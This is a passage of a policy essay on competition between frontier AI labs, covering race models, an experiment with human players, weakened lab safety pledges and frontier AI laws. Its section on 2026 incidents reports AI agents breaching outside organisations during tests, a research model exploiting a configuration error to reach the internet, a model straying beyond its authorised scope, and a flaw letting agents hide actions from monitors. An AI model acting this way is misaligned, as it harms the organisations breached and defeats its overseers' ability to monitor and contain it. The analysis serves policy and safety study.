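In Gan's model, a lab that nearly stops lowers the chance of catastrophe by 18 percentage points, and its rivals slow down somewhat too. But if the prize were smaller compared with what the labs keep anyway, rivals would respond to a small slowdown by speeding up. Gan also assumes that each lab contributes a third of the danger when all three move at the same pace. If the worry is that any single lab might build something uncontrollable, one careful lab out of three would probably help less.

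### Safety floors and open research

The White House accord doesn't slow the race in Gan's model, because each lab still gains as much as before by going faster. If every lab in the model had to spend 25% of its computing power on safety, with no limit on speed, the chance of catastrophe would fall from 75% to 53.6%. The labs would offset some of the added safety by going faster, raising their research share from 50% to 75%. Adding a common rule on speed to the same safety spending would bring the chance down to 4.1%.

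The model probably exaggerates how far labs would do this. A lab that spends 25% of its computing power on safety and 75% on research has none left for customers. Gan leaves customer revenue out of the labs' payoffs, but real labs need it to pay for their computers. Even so, a reduction of more than 21 percentage points would make the safety floor well worth having. The result is an argument for adding a speed limit to the floor.

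A floor might also shift safety work from one company to another. Suppose a bank wants 10 units of checking on an AI system before using it. The lab does 4 and the bank does the other 6. If a law makes the lab do 7, the bank may cut its checks to 3, leaving customers no safer than before. These numbers are invented too, and a lab's checks rarely substitute perfectly for a bank's. The problem doesn't arise with accidents inside a lab, because no bank has checked an unreleased model. But a law that sets a minimum for labs may need to stop the companies that build on their models from doing less.

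Open research would also slow the labs in Gan's model. If every lab published its capability findings immediately, none could get ahead by doing more research. Each lab would also share fully in the danger from its own discoveries, since everyone would be working from them. The labs would then choose the same slow pace as under a common rule. Publishing a finished AI model's parameters, as DeepSeek does, isn't enough, because a company can keep the research behind its next model private. Gan lists three ways real openness falls short: companies publish late, they keep some work secret, and foreign rivals can read what they publish. A lab could get an advantage from any of these, so openness, like a common rule, would need a good deal of enforcement.

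### How far to trust the numbers

Gan takes the 75% and the 18 months from a worked example by the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, and describes them as illustrative. He also assumes that racing labs put half their computing power into research, and chooses the value of $\kappa$ to produce that share. The model therefore shows how strong the contest would have to be to explain a race of that speed, given his other assumptions, but it can't be evidence that labs race.

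For some inputs, no value of $\kappa$ works. The fit fails if:

- the period lasts less than about 13 months at full speed;
- the chance of catastrophe at full speed is below about 11.8%;
- a 12-month pause at the start would still leave that chance above about 49%; or
- more than about 79% of the danger comes from having powerful models at all, and not from advancing to new ones.

A failed fit doesn't mean the labs would behave well. If Gan keeps $\kappa$ at its original value and shortens the period to 12 months, the labs race even harder. When the chance of catastrophe is very low, they put more than half their computing power into research even without a contest.

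The 11.8% threshold matters because many experts estimate a lower risk. Gan cites surveys in which the median AI researcher put it at 5% to 10%. He argues that his model's figure should be higher than general estimates because it applies only if AI development takes off very quickly. He also tries a figure of 25%, and a common rule still lowers the chance of catastrophe to 3.8%. A common rule therefore helps even without the most pessimistic input, though how much it helps depends on that input.

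### An experiment with human players

In *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment*, Elias Fernández Domingos and The Anh Han, who also led the work on regulation zones, recruited people online and paired them to play technology companies. In every round, each player chose either safe development, which moved them forward one step, or unsafe development, which moved them 1.5 steps and paid more immediately. The game lasted at least five rounds, after which each round had a 20% chance of being the last. The player who had gone furthest won £2.

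A winner who had chosen unsafe development could suffer a setback and lose everything earned in the race. The chance of this was the share of rounds in which they had made that choice, multiplied by the maximum risk set for their group (10%, 60% or 90%). At the 60% level, a winner who had chosen unsafe development in half the rounds had a 30% chance of losing everything. The main analysis covers 2,888 decisions by 338 people.

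The data didn't support the hypotheses the researchers had registered in advance. They expected people to play more safely when the maximum risk was 90% than when it was 60%, but players chose the unsafe option 56.4% of the time at 90% and 55.8% at 60%. They also expected people's attitudes to risk to influence how they played, but a separate test of those attitudes didn't predict their choices.

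The researchers added the 10% group after seeing some of these results. Its members chose the unsafe option more often, 64.0% of the time, possibly because the risk was lower. The comparison is weak, though, because the groups were run at different times and 69% of the people in the 10% group were South African, compared with 23% in the 60% group. Once the researchers controlled for nationality and other characteristics, the difference was no longer statistically significant.

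After their original hypotheses failed, the researchers looked for other patterns in an exploratory analysis. The strongest pattern in the main analysis was that people tended to copy unsafe rivals. In the simpler regressions, the odds that a player chose the unsafe option were more than twice as high if the other player had just done so. Players who took risks in the first round also tended to take more of them later.

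The effect in the paper's title, that followers take more risks, is plausible, but the evidence for it is much weaker. When both players had been safe in the previous round, those who had fallen behind did seem more likely to choose unsafe development, but this was only just significant in one of the two full regressions ($p = 0.048$) and wasn't significant in the other ($p = 0.113$). When players had just made an unsafe choice themselves, the estimates suggest the opposite, that those who were ahead were more likely to take another risk. It is also hard to separate cause from effect, because players get ahead by making unsafe choices.

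Fernández Domingos and Han also worked out how self-interested players should behave if they had to pick one of four simple strategies. At the 90% risk level, the only equilibrium is for both to start safe and then copy each other, so that neither ever takes a risk. But real players took risks in more than half of their decisions. Some people will race even when it's probably against their own interests, so fear of disaster may not restrain the labs as it does in the high-hazard region of Fudenberg and Koh's model.

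### From the models to real labs

The experiment gives researchers hypotheses to test on real labs, such as that a lab will shorten its testing soon after a rival does, or that labs that begin by cutting corners will keep doing so. It can't show how strongly a lab would react, because a board with lawyers, investors and safety staff may behave very differently from someone playing for £2.

The experiment also can't show whether a common rule would work, because no group played under one. It can't show how much of the risk-taking was due to competition either, because every player had a rival. A setback hurt only the player who suffered it, while the case for regulation is mainly about harm to others.

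The theoretical models are more useful for identifying which facts matter than for choosing a policy. In them, fining the labs, showing them what their rivals are doing, or leaving them alone can each be the right policy, depending on how dangerous the technology is and how much a head start is worth. Nobody knows either quantity well, and estimates of the danger vary enormously.

The models also mostly assume that all the labs agree about the danger, which real labs don't. In the earlier example, one of the two invented labs might put the chance of disaster at 20% if one lab goes fast and 35% if both do, while the other puts it at 45% and 60%. The optimist will go fast whatever its rival does. The pessimist would have been careful with a careful rival, but it now faces a fast one, so it goes fast too. A single lab that doubts the danger can therefore start a race, and sharing information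 about speed won't help if the labs still disagree about the risk. A penalty could stop the optimist without changing its mind.

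## Has competition lowered safety at the labs? The record from 2023 to 2026

The leading labs weakened several of their most important safety promises between 2023 and 2026. In 2026 some of them also stopped valuable work for safety reasons when no law required it. It's hard to say how far competition explains either, because nobody can observe what Anthropic or OpenAI would have done without rivals. A company's claim that its competitors left it no choice is some evidence, but it's also a convenient excuse. An internal order to skip a test in order to launch before a rival would be much stronger evidence, but none of the cases below includes comparable evidence.

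### Anthropic drops its pledge to pause

Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 2.2* (2025) describes "a public commitment not to train or deploy" models that could cause catastrophic harm unless the company has safeguards that keep the risk acceptable. Version 3.0, which took effect on 24 February 2026, dropped that commitment. Anthropic now keeps one list of measures it plans to take whatever its rivals do, and another of measures it thinks every frontier developer should take. Some of the most demanding safeguards are now only on the second list.

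Anthropic (2026) gave three reasons. First, its tests couldn't show clearly whether a model had crossed a danger threshold. For example, its models passed most quick tests of biological knowledge, so it could no longer argue that the risk was low, but the results didn't show that the risk was high either. Second, the political climate had turned against regulation. Third, one company alone might be unable to provide some of the safeguards that later models would need. The research institute RAND had judged its highest security standard, meant to stop the most capable state hackers, "currently not possible".

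Little of that is about competition, but the policy itself gives competition a bigger role. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (July 2026) attributes the change to a collective-action problem in which "the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace" if one developer paused and the others didn't. Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* reports that an executive told Time magazine that unilateral commitments didn't make sense "if competitors are blazing ahead".

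In this case, Anthropic itself blames competition for its decision to weaken the pledge. That isn't proof, and the company acknowledges in its policy that the situation it describes "has not yet arisen". Anthropic gave up the pledge because it expected to have to choose between pausing and keeping up with rivals. A lab without rivals would have had the same trouble with ambiguous tests and impossible security standards, but it could have kept its pledge and waited for the science to improve. Competition probably mattered because waiting would have meant falling behind.

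The change did less immediate damage than it might seem because Anthropic didn't lower any of its existing safeguards, as GovAI, an AI policy research group, points out in *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*. The company also promised detailed risk reports every three to six months, with outside review in some circumstances. In April it clarified that it remained free to pause whenever it saw fit. But this doesn't commit it to pausing, and it could still create a danger that it describes in a risk report.

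The old promise was also looser than many people thought. *Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, a personal account from inside Anthropic, says the policy had always included a warning that the company might revise key commitments if other developers didn't make similar ones.

Anthropic's new policy still requires the company to delay development or deployment in two situations. Both involve what it calls highly capable models, roughly those that could replace its whole research staff or dramatically speed up AI progress.

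- If Anthropic has such a model, or soon will, and has clear evidence that no competitor is close, it must make a strong case that it has contained the catastrophic risk. It will delay until it can, or until it no longer has a significant lead.
- If it has strong evidence that every competitor with such a model can make that case, it must match or exceed their level of safety.

The policy doesn't require a delay in a close race where at least one rival is careless, which is the situation people worry about most. Anthropic says it would "strongly consider" pausing in other cases.

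By Anthropic's account, earlier changes to the policy had little to do with rivals. In October 2024 Anthropic admitted it had finished one round of tests three days late and left out some basic techniques for drawing out a model's full abilities. It then lengthened the interval between rounds from three months to six, saying this would avoid rushed work. In March 2025 it dropped a commitment to define the tests for each new safety level in advance. In May it narrowed one of its security standards to exclude more kinds of malicious insider, the same month it first applied that standard to a model. Anthropic gave technical reasons for all these changes. Commercial pressure is a possible cause, since a narrower standard is quicker to meet, but there's no direct evidence of it.

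### OpenAI's clause about careless rivals

In April 2025 OpenAI revised its safety framework to cover the possibility that a rival might release a dangerous model without comparable safeguards. Under OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework*, the company may then lower its own requirements for that kind of danger. It must first confirm rigorously that the release has happened, and three conditions apply:

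- The change must not meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm.
- OpenAI must announce publicly that it is making the change.
- Its safeguards must remain more protective than the rival's, and it must share information to support that claim.

Suppose, using invented numbers, that OpenAI's filters block 95% of requests for help with a weapon, and a rival releases an equally capable model that blocks only 50%. Most people who want that help will go to the rival, so OpenAI could argue that lowering its own figure to 60%, still above the rival's, would add little danger. The argument is reasonable for one lab alone, but if every careful lab follows it, one careless release can weaken safeguards across the industry. If the rival then fixes its filters, the other labs' weakened filters become the main danger.

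Fortune reported criticism of this clause when it came out. But the clause shows only that OpenAI planned for careless competitors, and I know of no announcement that the company has used it. In cybersecurity, OpenAI says it instead strengthened its safeguards with each launch after February 2026. A less noticed part of the framework may matter more in practice. When OpenAI's internal safety group decides whether a model's safeguards are good enough, it also considers the risk from other companies' models already in use. A careless rival could therefore affect an ordinary launch decision without OpenAI announcing an exception.

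The same revision removed persuasion from the dangers the framework tracks. OpenAI said the problem needed solutions across society and didn't fit its definition of severe harm, reasons that may be wrong but don't concern competition with other labs.

### Shorter tests and missing documents

The Decoder's *OpenAI updates risk framework to assess advanced AI capabilities* noted that the update came shortly after reports that OpenAI had greatly shortened its safety reviews since GPT-4. In 2025, critics also accused OpenAI, Google and xAI of releasing models without the safety documents that normally accompany a launch. These documents explain which dangers a company tested for and what it found, so outsiders can't judge the testing without them.

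Both are what we'd expect from companies in a hurry. Competition is a plausible cause, but this evidence doesn't establish it. Shorter reviews also aren't necessarily worse. OpenAI's framework uses automated tests for every model it covers and reserves slower work, such as laboratory studies, for cases that need it, so automation could explain some of the time saved.

OpenAI and Google DeepMind later improved, while xAI got worse. Competition alone can't explain the difference, because all three companies were in the same race. The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026), in which seven experts graded nine companies on evidence up to 3 June, put OpenAI first for risk assessment because of its broad tests and use of outside testers. Google DeepMind had extended its framework to cover manipulation, misalignment and the use of models inside the company. At xAI, the reviewers found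 no evidence of a meaningful safety team, and no procedure linking dangerous test results to decisions about releasing models.

The law may explain some of the improvement. Five companies, including xAI, published or updated fuller frameworks as deadlines under American and European rules approached. OpenAI (2026) published a separate governance framework in May to show how its practices matched California's law and the European Union's code of practice. This is modest evidence that legal duties can get companies to publish safety documents even while they compete.

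### How companies kept the Seoul commitments

The *AI Safety Index* includes the Seoul commitments of 2024 among its 37 indicators. Its broader findings suggest that most of the big American labs published a safety framework, as they had promised, and then weakened their commitment to stop at the danger limits they had set.

Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta and xAI have all published frameworks, though the reviewers complained that some lacked numerical thresholds, independent audits or a clear statement of who makes decisions. Z.ai, which had also signed in Seoul, had published none, and the reviewers told Mistral, another signatory, to publish a full one. Neither company was leading the race, and a framework isn't expensive to write, so pressure from rivals is a weak excuse for not having one.

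The reviewers found that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta had all weakened or abandoned pledges to pause on their own as a model approached its danger limits, though only some cited what competitors might do. The reviewers called this "moving the goalposts", according to Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* (2026). The changes are hard to reconcile with the Seoul commitments, which had no exception for careless rivals.

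Stuart Russell, a Berkeley computer scientist who sat on the panel, linked the retreat to competition. He said the capabilities race had "become more extreme" and that companies now planned to release systems even when doing so was demonstrably unsafe. His judgment covers several companies at once, and some of the individual changes support it better than others. The institute that publishes the index also campaigns for slower AI development. The panel graded the companies independently, but the institute's views may have influenced what it chose to measure.

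### The intrusions of 2026

METR investigated the July attack on Hugging Face, which happened during a cybersecurity test. Its *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration...* (2026) concluded that the behavior of OpenAI's agents seemed aimed mainly at understanding how the test was scored.

OpenAI's accounts point to failures of containment and monitoring. *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (OpenAI, 2026) says the company had concentrated its monitoring on the work it considered riskiest and hadn't applied it to every training run or test in which models used tools. Afterwards, the company separated risky work from the internet more strictly and removed shared services that attackers could exploit. *Path to Astra* (OpenAI, 2026) adds that the safeguards on the company's public products would have prevented the attack.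 In the company's simulation of the test, GPT-5.6 Sol without those safeguards tried to get into surrounding systems 56% of the time.

There were other intrusions. By October OpenAI had informed more than 100 organisations about unauthorised activity connected to its agents, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026). Anthropic disclosed at the end of July that its models had breached three organisations during misconfigured tests, Anadolu Agency reported.

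These explanations involve badly configured systems, gaps in monitoring and models that went beyond their instructions. A lab might leave such gaps because it is racing and doesn't want to spend time closing them, or because it hadn't foreseen the danger, so competition is only a possible cause of the intrusions. The expense of the repairs might also tempt a lab to economise. OpenAI estimates that its new monitoring adds about 20% to the computing cost of the model activity it covers.

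### Pauses that no law required

The best evidence against a simple race to the bottom is what OpenAI and Anthropic did next.

| Lab | What it stopped | What prompted it | How long it lasted |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, by 20 July | Internal access to a model built for long tasks | Failures that earlier tests had missed | Until it added new tests and monitoring, when it restored limited access |
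| OpenAI, August | Some training of its latest models | The Hugging Face attack and signs that Astra might have critical hacking abilities | Two weeks, but its largest planned run waited until 28 August |
| Anthropic, August | Cybersecurity tests by outsiders and its riskier training environments | Probably the intrusions by its own models | Several weeks |
| OpenAI, September | Training and internal use of its most capable models | A research model got onto the internet | 11 days |
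| OpenAI, September | The planned October release of GPT-6.1 Astra | Internal safety tests | It shelved the release |

OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) describes the first of these. A model that could work for a long time on hard problems also had more chances to do something unwanted, and OpenAI's tests before internal release had missed the new kinds of failure.

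The August pause applied to reinforcement learning, a stage of training that rewards a model for good results. On 7 August, OpenAI had announced in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) that it couldn't rule out that Astra had reached the highest danger level in its framework. The framework already required extra safeguards during development for any model at that level, or forecast to reach it. So by pausing, OpenAI was partly keeping a voluntary promise when doing so was expensive. The pause didn't stop everything, since some research resumed under tighter controls, and OpenAI moved safety work to the new environments first. It released Astra on 3 September, 27 days after the warning.

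On 20 September a research model used a configuration error to get limited internet access, and OpenAI paused training again. It had teams of agents try to escape from its research environments. They found previously unknown flaws, and some reached the live internet, according to The Tribune's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI model training after 11-day pause over security concerns*. OpenAI fixed the flaws and resumed training on 1 October. METR and Redwood Research, another safety group, had separately found a weakness that could have let agents hide hundreds of actions from OpenAI's monitors. OpenAI said it had since patched every flaw affecting its production safeguards, but the two groups hadn't verified this.

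OpenAI's decision to withhold GPT-6.1 Astra is the most impressive case commercially, because the company gave up a release it could have sold. Reuters reported in *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests, WSJ reports* (2026) that the model didn't reliably stay within its authorised scope in internal tests. OpenAI confirmed in *Managing frontier AI risk*, published in November, that it had held the model back to meet its safety standards. Anthropic disclosed its own halts on 31 August in *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026).

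These decisions are evidence that competition doesn't always override safety. OpenAI also seems to have remained among the leading labs despite them, though the effect of lost training time might take longer to appear.

But the two training pauses lasted 25 days in total, and both followed the discovery that OpenAI couldn't contain its own models. A company in that position has plenty of selfish reasons to stop. A harder test of a lab's willingness to pause would be a danger that took six months to fix and fell mainly on other people, and no leading lab has publicly faced such a danger. OpenAI also decided for itself when its safeguards were good enough to start again. The *AI Safety Index* had already recommended that the company take away its leaders' power to overrule its internal safety group.

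### Whether rivals followed

Little evidence suggests that other labs stopped because OpenAI had. Anthropic's halts came at about the same time as OpenAI's August pause, but Anthropic had its own intrusions to deal with. Google began a run of four releases in seven weeks around the time OpenAI was resuming work after its second pause. This doesn't show that Google was careless, since it may have had no comparable problem to fix, but OpenAI couldn't count on other labs to wait.

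Anthropic's decision in November to delay its next big training run looks more like an attempt to slow the race, because no incident prompted it. The decision came about seven weeks after OpenAI resumed training, so it is hard to describe as a response to OpenAI's pause.

The labs have copied one another more readily on openness. OpenAI had matched Anthropic's promise to let in outside evaluators, and acted on it within about two months. OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments*, dated 16 November, names Apollo Research, METR, Transluce and Goodfire as its first assessors and sets out rules for conflicts of interest, disputes and publication. Competition for a good reputation seems to have made OpenAI safer, or at least easier to check. Letting evaluators in is a much smaller sacrifice for a lab than waiting for a rival, which may be why labs did it first.

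### Do the weakest labs drag down the rest?

The gap between the best and worst labs is large, and it grew in the first half of 2026. The December scores come from the Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2025), which scores labs from 0 (an F) to 4 (an A).

| Developer | December 2025 | July 2026 | Latest grade |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 2.67 | 2.66 | C+ |
| OpenAI | 2.31 | 2.28 | C |
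| Google DeepMind | 2.08 | 2.01 | C |
| Meta | 1.10 | 1.32 | D+ |
| Z.ai | 1.12 | 0.88 | D- |
| Alibaba Cloud | 0.98 | 0.87 | D- |
| xAI | 1.17 | 0.65 | F |
| DeepSeek | 1.02 | 0.47 | F |
| Mistral | Not graded | 0.33 | F |

No lab scored above a D+ for dealing with existential risk, and the highest overall grade was a C+. Between the two editions, xAI and DeepSeek each lost more than half a point, while the top three labs lost an average of about 0.04. If careless labs were quickly pulling down the careful ones, we'd expect the top scores to have fallen more. The comparison is rough, because the institute added indicators for military work and serious incidents between editions. Six months may also be too short for the effect to appear.

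The three labs with the best safety scores were also the three with the most capable models in October, in the same order. That fits the idea that companies take more risks when they fall behind, which the experiment with human players only weakly supported. The leaders may also score better because they have more money for safety staff and publish more of what they do.

A high-scoring lab's models can still do serious damage. The known intrusions of 2026 came from OpenAI and Anthropic, the two highest-scoring companies. They had some of the most capable models, and they looked for problems and disclosed them. A low-scoring lab with weak monitoring could have similar incidents without noticing. So the low scorers may be more dangerous relative to what their models can do, while the leaders may still pose more danger in total.

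The laggards have so far mainly influenced what the leaders are willing to promise. Anthropic has a duty to match its competitors' safety only if every rival with a highly capable model can make a strong case for its own safety. Mistral's F grade doesn't affect that duty, because Mistral isn't close to having such a model. If a company with Mistral's safety practices did build one, the duty could lapse without either company breaking a promise.

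## Which developers the existing laws and bills would bind

A common rule can make careless labs more careful only if it covers them. The European Union, California, New York and Illinois have all passed laws on frontier AI, while Congress has many competing bills but hasn't passed one. Most of these laws and bills cover developers based on the size of their training runs, revenue or spending. Size is fairly easy to measure, but it's a poor indicator of how careful a company is.

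### Laws already passed

The EU AI Act has the lowest compute threshold. It presumes that a general-purpose model poses "systemic risk" if its training used more than $10^{25}$ FLOP, and the European Commission can designate a model below the threshold that is just as capable. Any company that puts such a model on the EU market, wherever the company is based, has to test the model, reduce its risks, protect it against theft and report serious incidents, even if the company publishes the parameters. But a model that a lab uses only for its own research generally isn't on the market, so the Act does much less about dangers inside the lab.

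The Commission has been able to enforce these duties since 2 August 2026. It can fine a company up to 3% of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher, and can make it restrict, withdraw or recall a model. For Anthropic, 3% of revenue at the October rate would be about $2.4 billion. A Code of Practice sets out one way to comply. Signing is optional, and Meta refused in 2025, but a company that doesn't sign has the same legal duties and must show compliance another way.

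California's SB 53 covers developers that train a model with more than $10^{26}$ FLOP, ten times the EU AI Act's threshold. They must publish basic information about each new model when they release it, and report critical safety incidents to the state, usually within 15 days. Those with annual revenue above $500 million must also publish a safety framework, follow it, and send the state regular summaries of the risks from models they use internally. Only these larger developers can be fined, up to $1 million per violation. Anthropic earned that much about every six and a half minutes in October. The state can't block a model.

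New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect in January 2027, has a similar size test for its main duties and gives developers 72 hours to report an incident. Illinois's SB 315 is the first state law to require annual independent audits of frontier models, according to *AI: The Washington Report* (July 2026). California passed two more laws in 2026, SB 813 and AB 1405. In their original versions, SB 813 had the state approve private bodies that could certify AI models, and AB 1405 had it register AI auditors. Both versions dealt mainly with who does the checking, and developers could choose whether to seek certification.

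CSIS's *Toward a Federal Framework* found that stricter state bills have mostly failed, while modest ones that mirror existing industry practice have become law. A modest law can still be useful. If the leading labs already publish frameworks and report incidents, requiring everyone to do so changes little for them and affects the laggards most, but only if the laggards are above the law's threshold.

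### The FRONTIER Act

The most detailed federal proposal is the *FRONTIER Act* (2026), or H.R. 9925. Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat, introduced it in the House of Representatives on 23 July with four colleagues, according to the Office of Rep. Jay Obernolte's *Obernolte, Trahan Introduce Bipartisan FRONTIER Act* (2026). It has three tiers, and each one adds to the duties of the tier below:

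- A frontier developer is any company that has trained a model with more than $10^{26}$ operations, or has started to. It must publish a report on each new model by the time it deploys it, and report critical safety incidents within 72 hours.
- A large frontier developer has also had revenue above $50 million and spent at least $1 billion on AI development over the past three years. It must publish a safety framework and follow it, pay for a yearly audit of whether it does, register with the Commerce Department, and report on the risks from its internal use of models, normally every three months.
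- A very large frontier developer has had revenue above $5 billion and spent at least $10 billion over the same period. It must hire an independent verification organisation, a private body with a government licence, to assess its safeguards at least every six months.

A new Under Secretary of Commerce would write minimum requirements for the frameworks, which partly meets the coalition's demand that the government set the standards. The licensed verifiers would have the looser task of judging whether a company's safeguards are good enough for a model's expected benefits to outweigh its catastrophic risk. A lab that expects its next model to cure several diseases could justify a lot of risk, and it's hard to see how a verifier would disprove that expectation. The verifiers would be immune from nearly all lawsuits if a model they had assessed caused a catastrophe, although they could lose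 their licences.

Under the bill, the Commerce Secretary could order any frontier developer, in any tier, to suspend or restrict a model that presents an "imminent catastrophic risk". The bill defines a catastrophe as a single incident that kills or seriously injures more than 50 people or does more than $1 billion in property damage. The model would have to cause the incident in one of several ways, such as helping someone make a weapon, carrying out a cyberattack or evading its developer's control. An order could apply to training and internal use as well as release. A provisional order would last up to 45 days. The Secretary would need a written finding to replace it with a 90-day order, and a new finding for each renewal.

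Developers could be fined up to $10 million a day for defying an emergency order and up to $1 million a day for most other violations. At its October rate, Anthropic took in about $220 million a day, so even the larger fine would be less than 5% of its daily revenue. A lab's executives would probably worry more about court injunctions and about prison terms of up to ten years for people who wilfully break an emergency order.

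The reporting and auditing duties would apply to every company in a tier at once, but an emergency order would name one developer. If two labs had equally dangerous models, the Secretary would need to justify a separate order against each. Like the state laws, the bill as introduced has no general limit on the pace of development.

### Anthropic's draft and the SAFE AI Act outline

In October 2026 Anthropic was privately showing members of Congress a bill based on its June policy framework, according to CNA's *Anthropic quietly pitches its own AI safety Bill to US lawmakers*, which cited Politico. The framework covers companies that train very large models and have more than $500 million in yearly AI revenue or spend more than $1 billion a year on AI research, according to Baker Botts' *Anthropic Proposes Its Own AI Safety Bill* (2026). Covered companies would test their models, publish safety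 plans and report major incidents. Outside evaluators registered with the Commerce Department would review them regularly.

The government could block a model only if it was foreseeable that the model would soon cause more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or over $1 billion in damage. The risk would also have to come from a biological weapon, a cyberattack or a model escaping its developer's control. Only the Commerce Department could suspend the model, and it would first have to persuade a federal judge in Washington, DC.

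Requiring the government to go to court gives a company some protection against an official with a grudge, but it also takes time, and the threshold is high. Baker Botts points out that no incident the labs have disclosed has done $1 billion in damage or killed large numbers of people. After an incident like the Hugging Face attack, the government would have to show that a far worse attack was imminent. Charlie Bullock of the Institute for Law & AI, a think tank, wrote on X that the draft was "pretty reasonable" but weaker than the FRONTIER Act, CNA reported.

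Amodei's outline of 30 November is stronger than the October draft. According to Common Dreams, it would let the government block a model that independent testing had found unsafe. It also adds the waiting period for recursive self-improvement. The November outline is therefore the better guide to what Anthropic supports, although the October draft is closer to being a law.

Representatives Sara Jacobs, Celeste Maloy and Don Beyer published an outline of a bipartisan SAFE AI Act on 19 November (Office of Rep. Sara Jacobs, *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation*, 2026). The comparison below leaves it out because an outline has no statutory text to apply to particular companies. Senator Mark Warner has proposed a different SAFE AI Act, under which the National Institute of Standards and Technology would lead model testing, according to Crowell &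 Moring's *Priorities And Prospects For AI Legislation In The New Congress* (2026).

| Instrument | Who is covered | From when | Main duties | Who checks | What the authorities can do |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act | Models above $10^{25}$ FLOP, and others the Commission designates | When the model goes on the EU market | Test, reduce risks, secure the model, report incidents | The company; the Commission can run its own evaluations | Fine up to 3% of turnover; restrict or recall the model |
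| California SB 53 | Developers above $10^{26}$ FLOP, with more duties above $500 million in annual revenue | Mostly release, with some reporting on internal use | Publish a framework and model reports; report incidents | The company | Fine up to $1 million per violation |
| New York RAISE Act | Similar size test for the main duties | January 2027, mostly at release | Publish a framework; report incidents within 72 hours | The company and a state office | Fine up to $1 million, or $3 million for a repeat |
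| Illinois SB 315 | Developers of frontier models | Yearly audits | Undergo an independent audit | Outside auditors | State enforcement |
| FRONTIER Act as introduced | Developers above $10^{26}$ operations, in three tiers | The start of training | Model and incident reports; then a framework and audit; then continuing assessment | Auditors, and licensed verifiers in the top tier | Fine; suspend training, use or release in an emergency |
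| Anthropic's draft | Very large models, plus over $500 million in AI revenue or $1 billion in research spending a year | Before and after release | Test, publish plans and reports, report incidents | Registered evaluators | Ask a federal judge to halt the model |

### Three invented developers

The table uses made-up figures for three developers: a rich American company that leads the field, an American startup that has trained a large model but sells almost nothing, and a foreign company that publishes its models' parameters.

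| | Leader | Startup | Foreign developer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Largest training run | $5 \times 10^{26}$ FLOP | $2 \times 10^{26}$ FLOP | $6 \times 10^{25}$ FLOP |
| Revenue, last year and last three years | $30 billion; $50 billion | $10 million; $20 million | $300 million; $600 million |
| AI spending, last year and last three years | $25 billion; $45 billion | $1.5 billion; $3 billion | $500 million; $1.2 billion |
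| EU AI Act | Covered | Covered if it releases the model in the EU | Covered |
| California SB 53 | All duties | Basic duties, with no fines | Outside |
| New York RAISE Act, main duties | Covered | Outside | Outside |
| FRONTIER Act | Top tier | Lowest tier | Outside |
| Anthropic's draft | Covered | Covered | Outside |

All the laws and bills cover the leader. The startup has spent $3 billion on AI, but the FRONTIER Act would not require it to write a safety framework or have an audit, because its revenue is below $50 million. If it didn't release its model and used it only to build a better one, it wouldn't have to publish a model report either. It would still have to report critical incidents, and the Commerce Secretary could still issue an emergency order against it. Anthropic's draft covers the startup because a company has to meet only one of the draft's two financial tests.

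The FRONTIER Act's higher tiers would cover a lab only if it met a spending test and had also earned more than $50 million over three years. *Congress Moves at Tech Pace*, a commentary on the bill, welcomes the spending test because it would catch labs "with modest revenue and enormous spend". Its example is Safe Superintelligence (SSI), a secretive lab that it says was last valued at $32 billion. The higher tiers would cover such a lab only if it also met the revenue test.

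No American measure in the table covers the foreign developer. If it trained its next model with $2 \times 10^{26}$ FLOP, the FRONTIER Act would put it in the middle tier, since the bill covers companies operating in foreign as well as interstate commerce. Collecting a fine from a company with no American assets would still be hard. An emergency order could require the developer to stop offering a model, but couldn't recall the copies people had already downloaded. The EU's law covers this developer, but the EU has the same problem enforcing it.

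Illinois isn't in the second table because its most distinctive feature is the audit. Under the FRONTIER Act, a national version of that audit would apply to the leader but not to the startup.

### Why size can miss the laggard

A compute threshold goes out of date as training becomes more efficient. Suppose a dangerous capability takes $3 \times 10^{26}$ FLOP to reach this year, and the computation needed falls by two-thirds every year. A follower could reach the same capability with $10^{26}$ FLOP next year and about $3 \times 10^{25}$ the year after. A law that covers only models trained with more than $10^{26}$ FLOP would apply to the first company but not to the followers. Those followers might be the least careful companies, and they would have the capability only a year later.

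The FRONTIER Act would make this problem worse, because the Under Secretary could raise its thresholds but not lower them. Under the Act, the thresholds are supposed to cover developers whose activities present catastrophic risk, and to account for more efficient algorithms and hardware. But if efficiency gains made smaller training runs dangerous, Congress would have to amend the law to cover them. The European Commission, by contrast, can raise or lower its threshold.

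A company can also train a small model on the outputs of a larger one, which researchers call distillation. The FRONTIER Act's count of computation includes the original training run and later fine-tuning, but doesn't mention the computation used to train the larger model. The bill addresses distillation only in its provision for emergency orders, which would extend to later models trained largely on the suspended model's outputs. But an order would bind only the developer it named, its affiliates and successors, and anyone knowingly working with them, so it wouldn't apply to a rival that had copied the model on its own.

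A revenue test has a different weakness, because a lab can be dangerous while selling little. The three labs with the best scores in the *AI Safety Index* are very large businesses, so a revenue test is sure to cover them. DeepSeek and Mistral, which got Fs, are much smaller. Counting affiliates' revenue, as the FRONTIER Act does, helps with labs that belong to rich groups, such as Meta's or Alibaba's, but not with independent labs funded by investors.

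There are good reasons to have thresholds anyway. They answer much of the objection about startups, and a follower's model may well be less dangerous than the leader's. A threshold is also easy to apply in advance. The alternatives have problems of their own:

- Lawmakers could weigh capability more heavily. The U.S. House of Representatives' *AI Incident Reporting Act* (2026), a bill on the website of Representative Nathaniel Moran, tells officials to give "particular weight" to whether a model can do the things that developers would have to report, or presents a significant risk of doing them.
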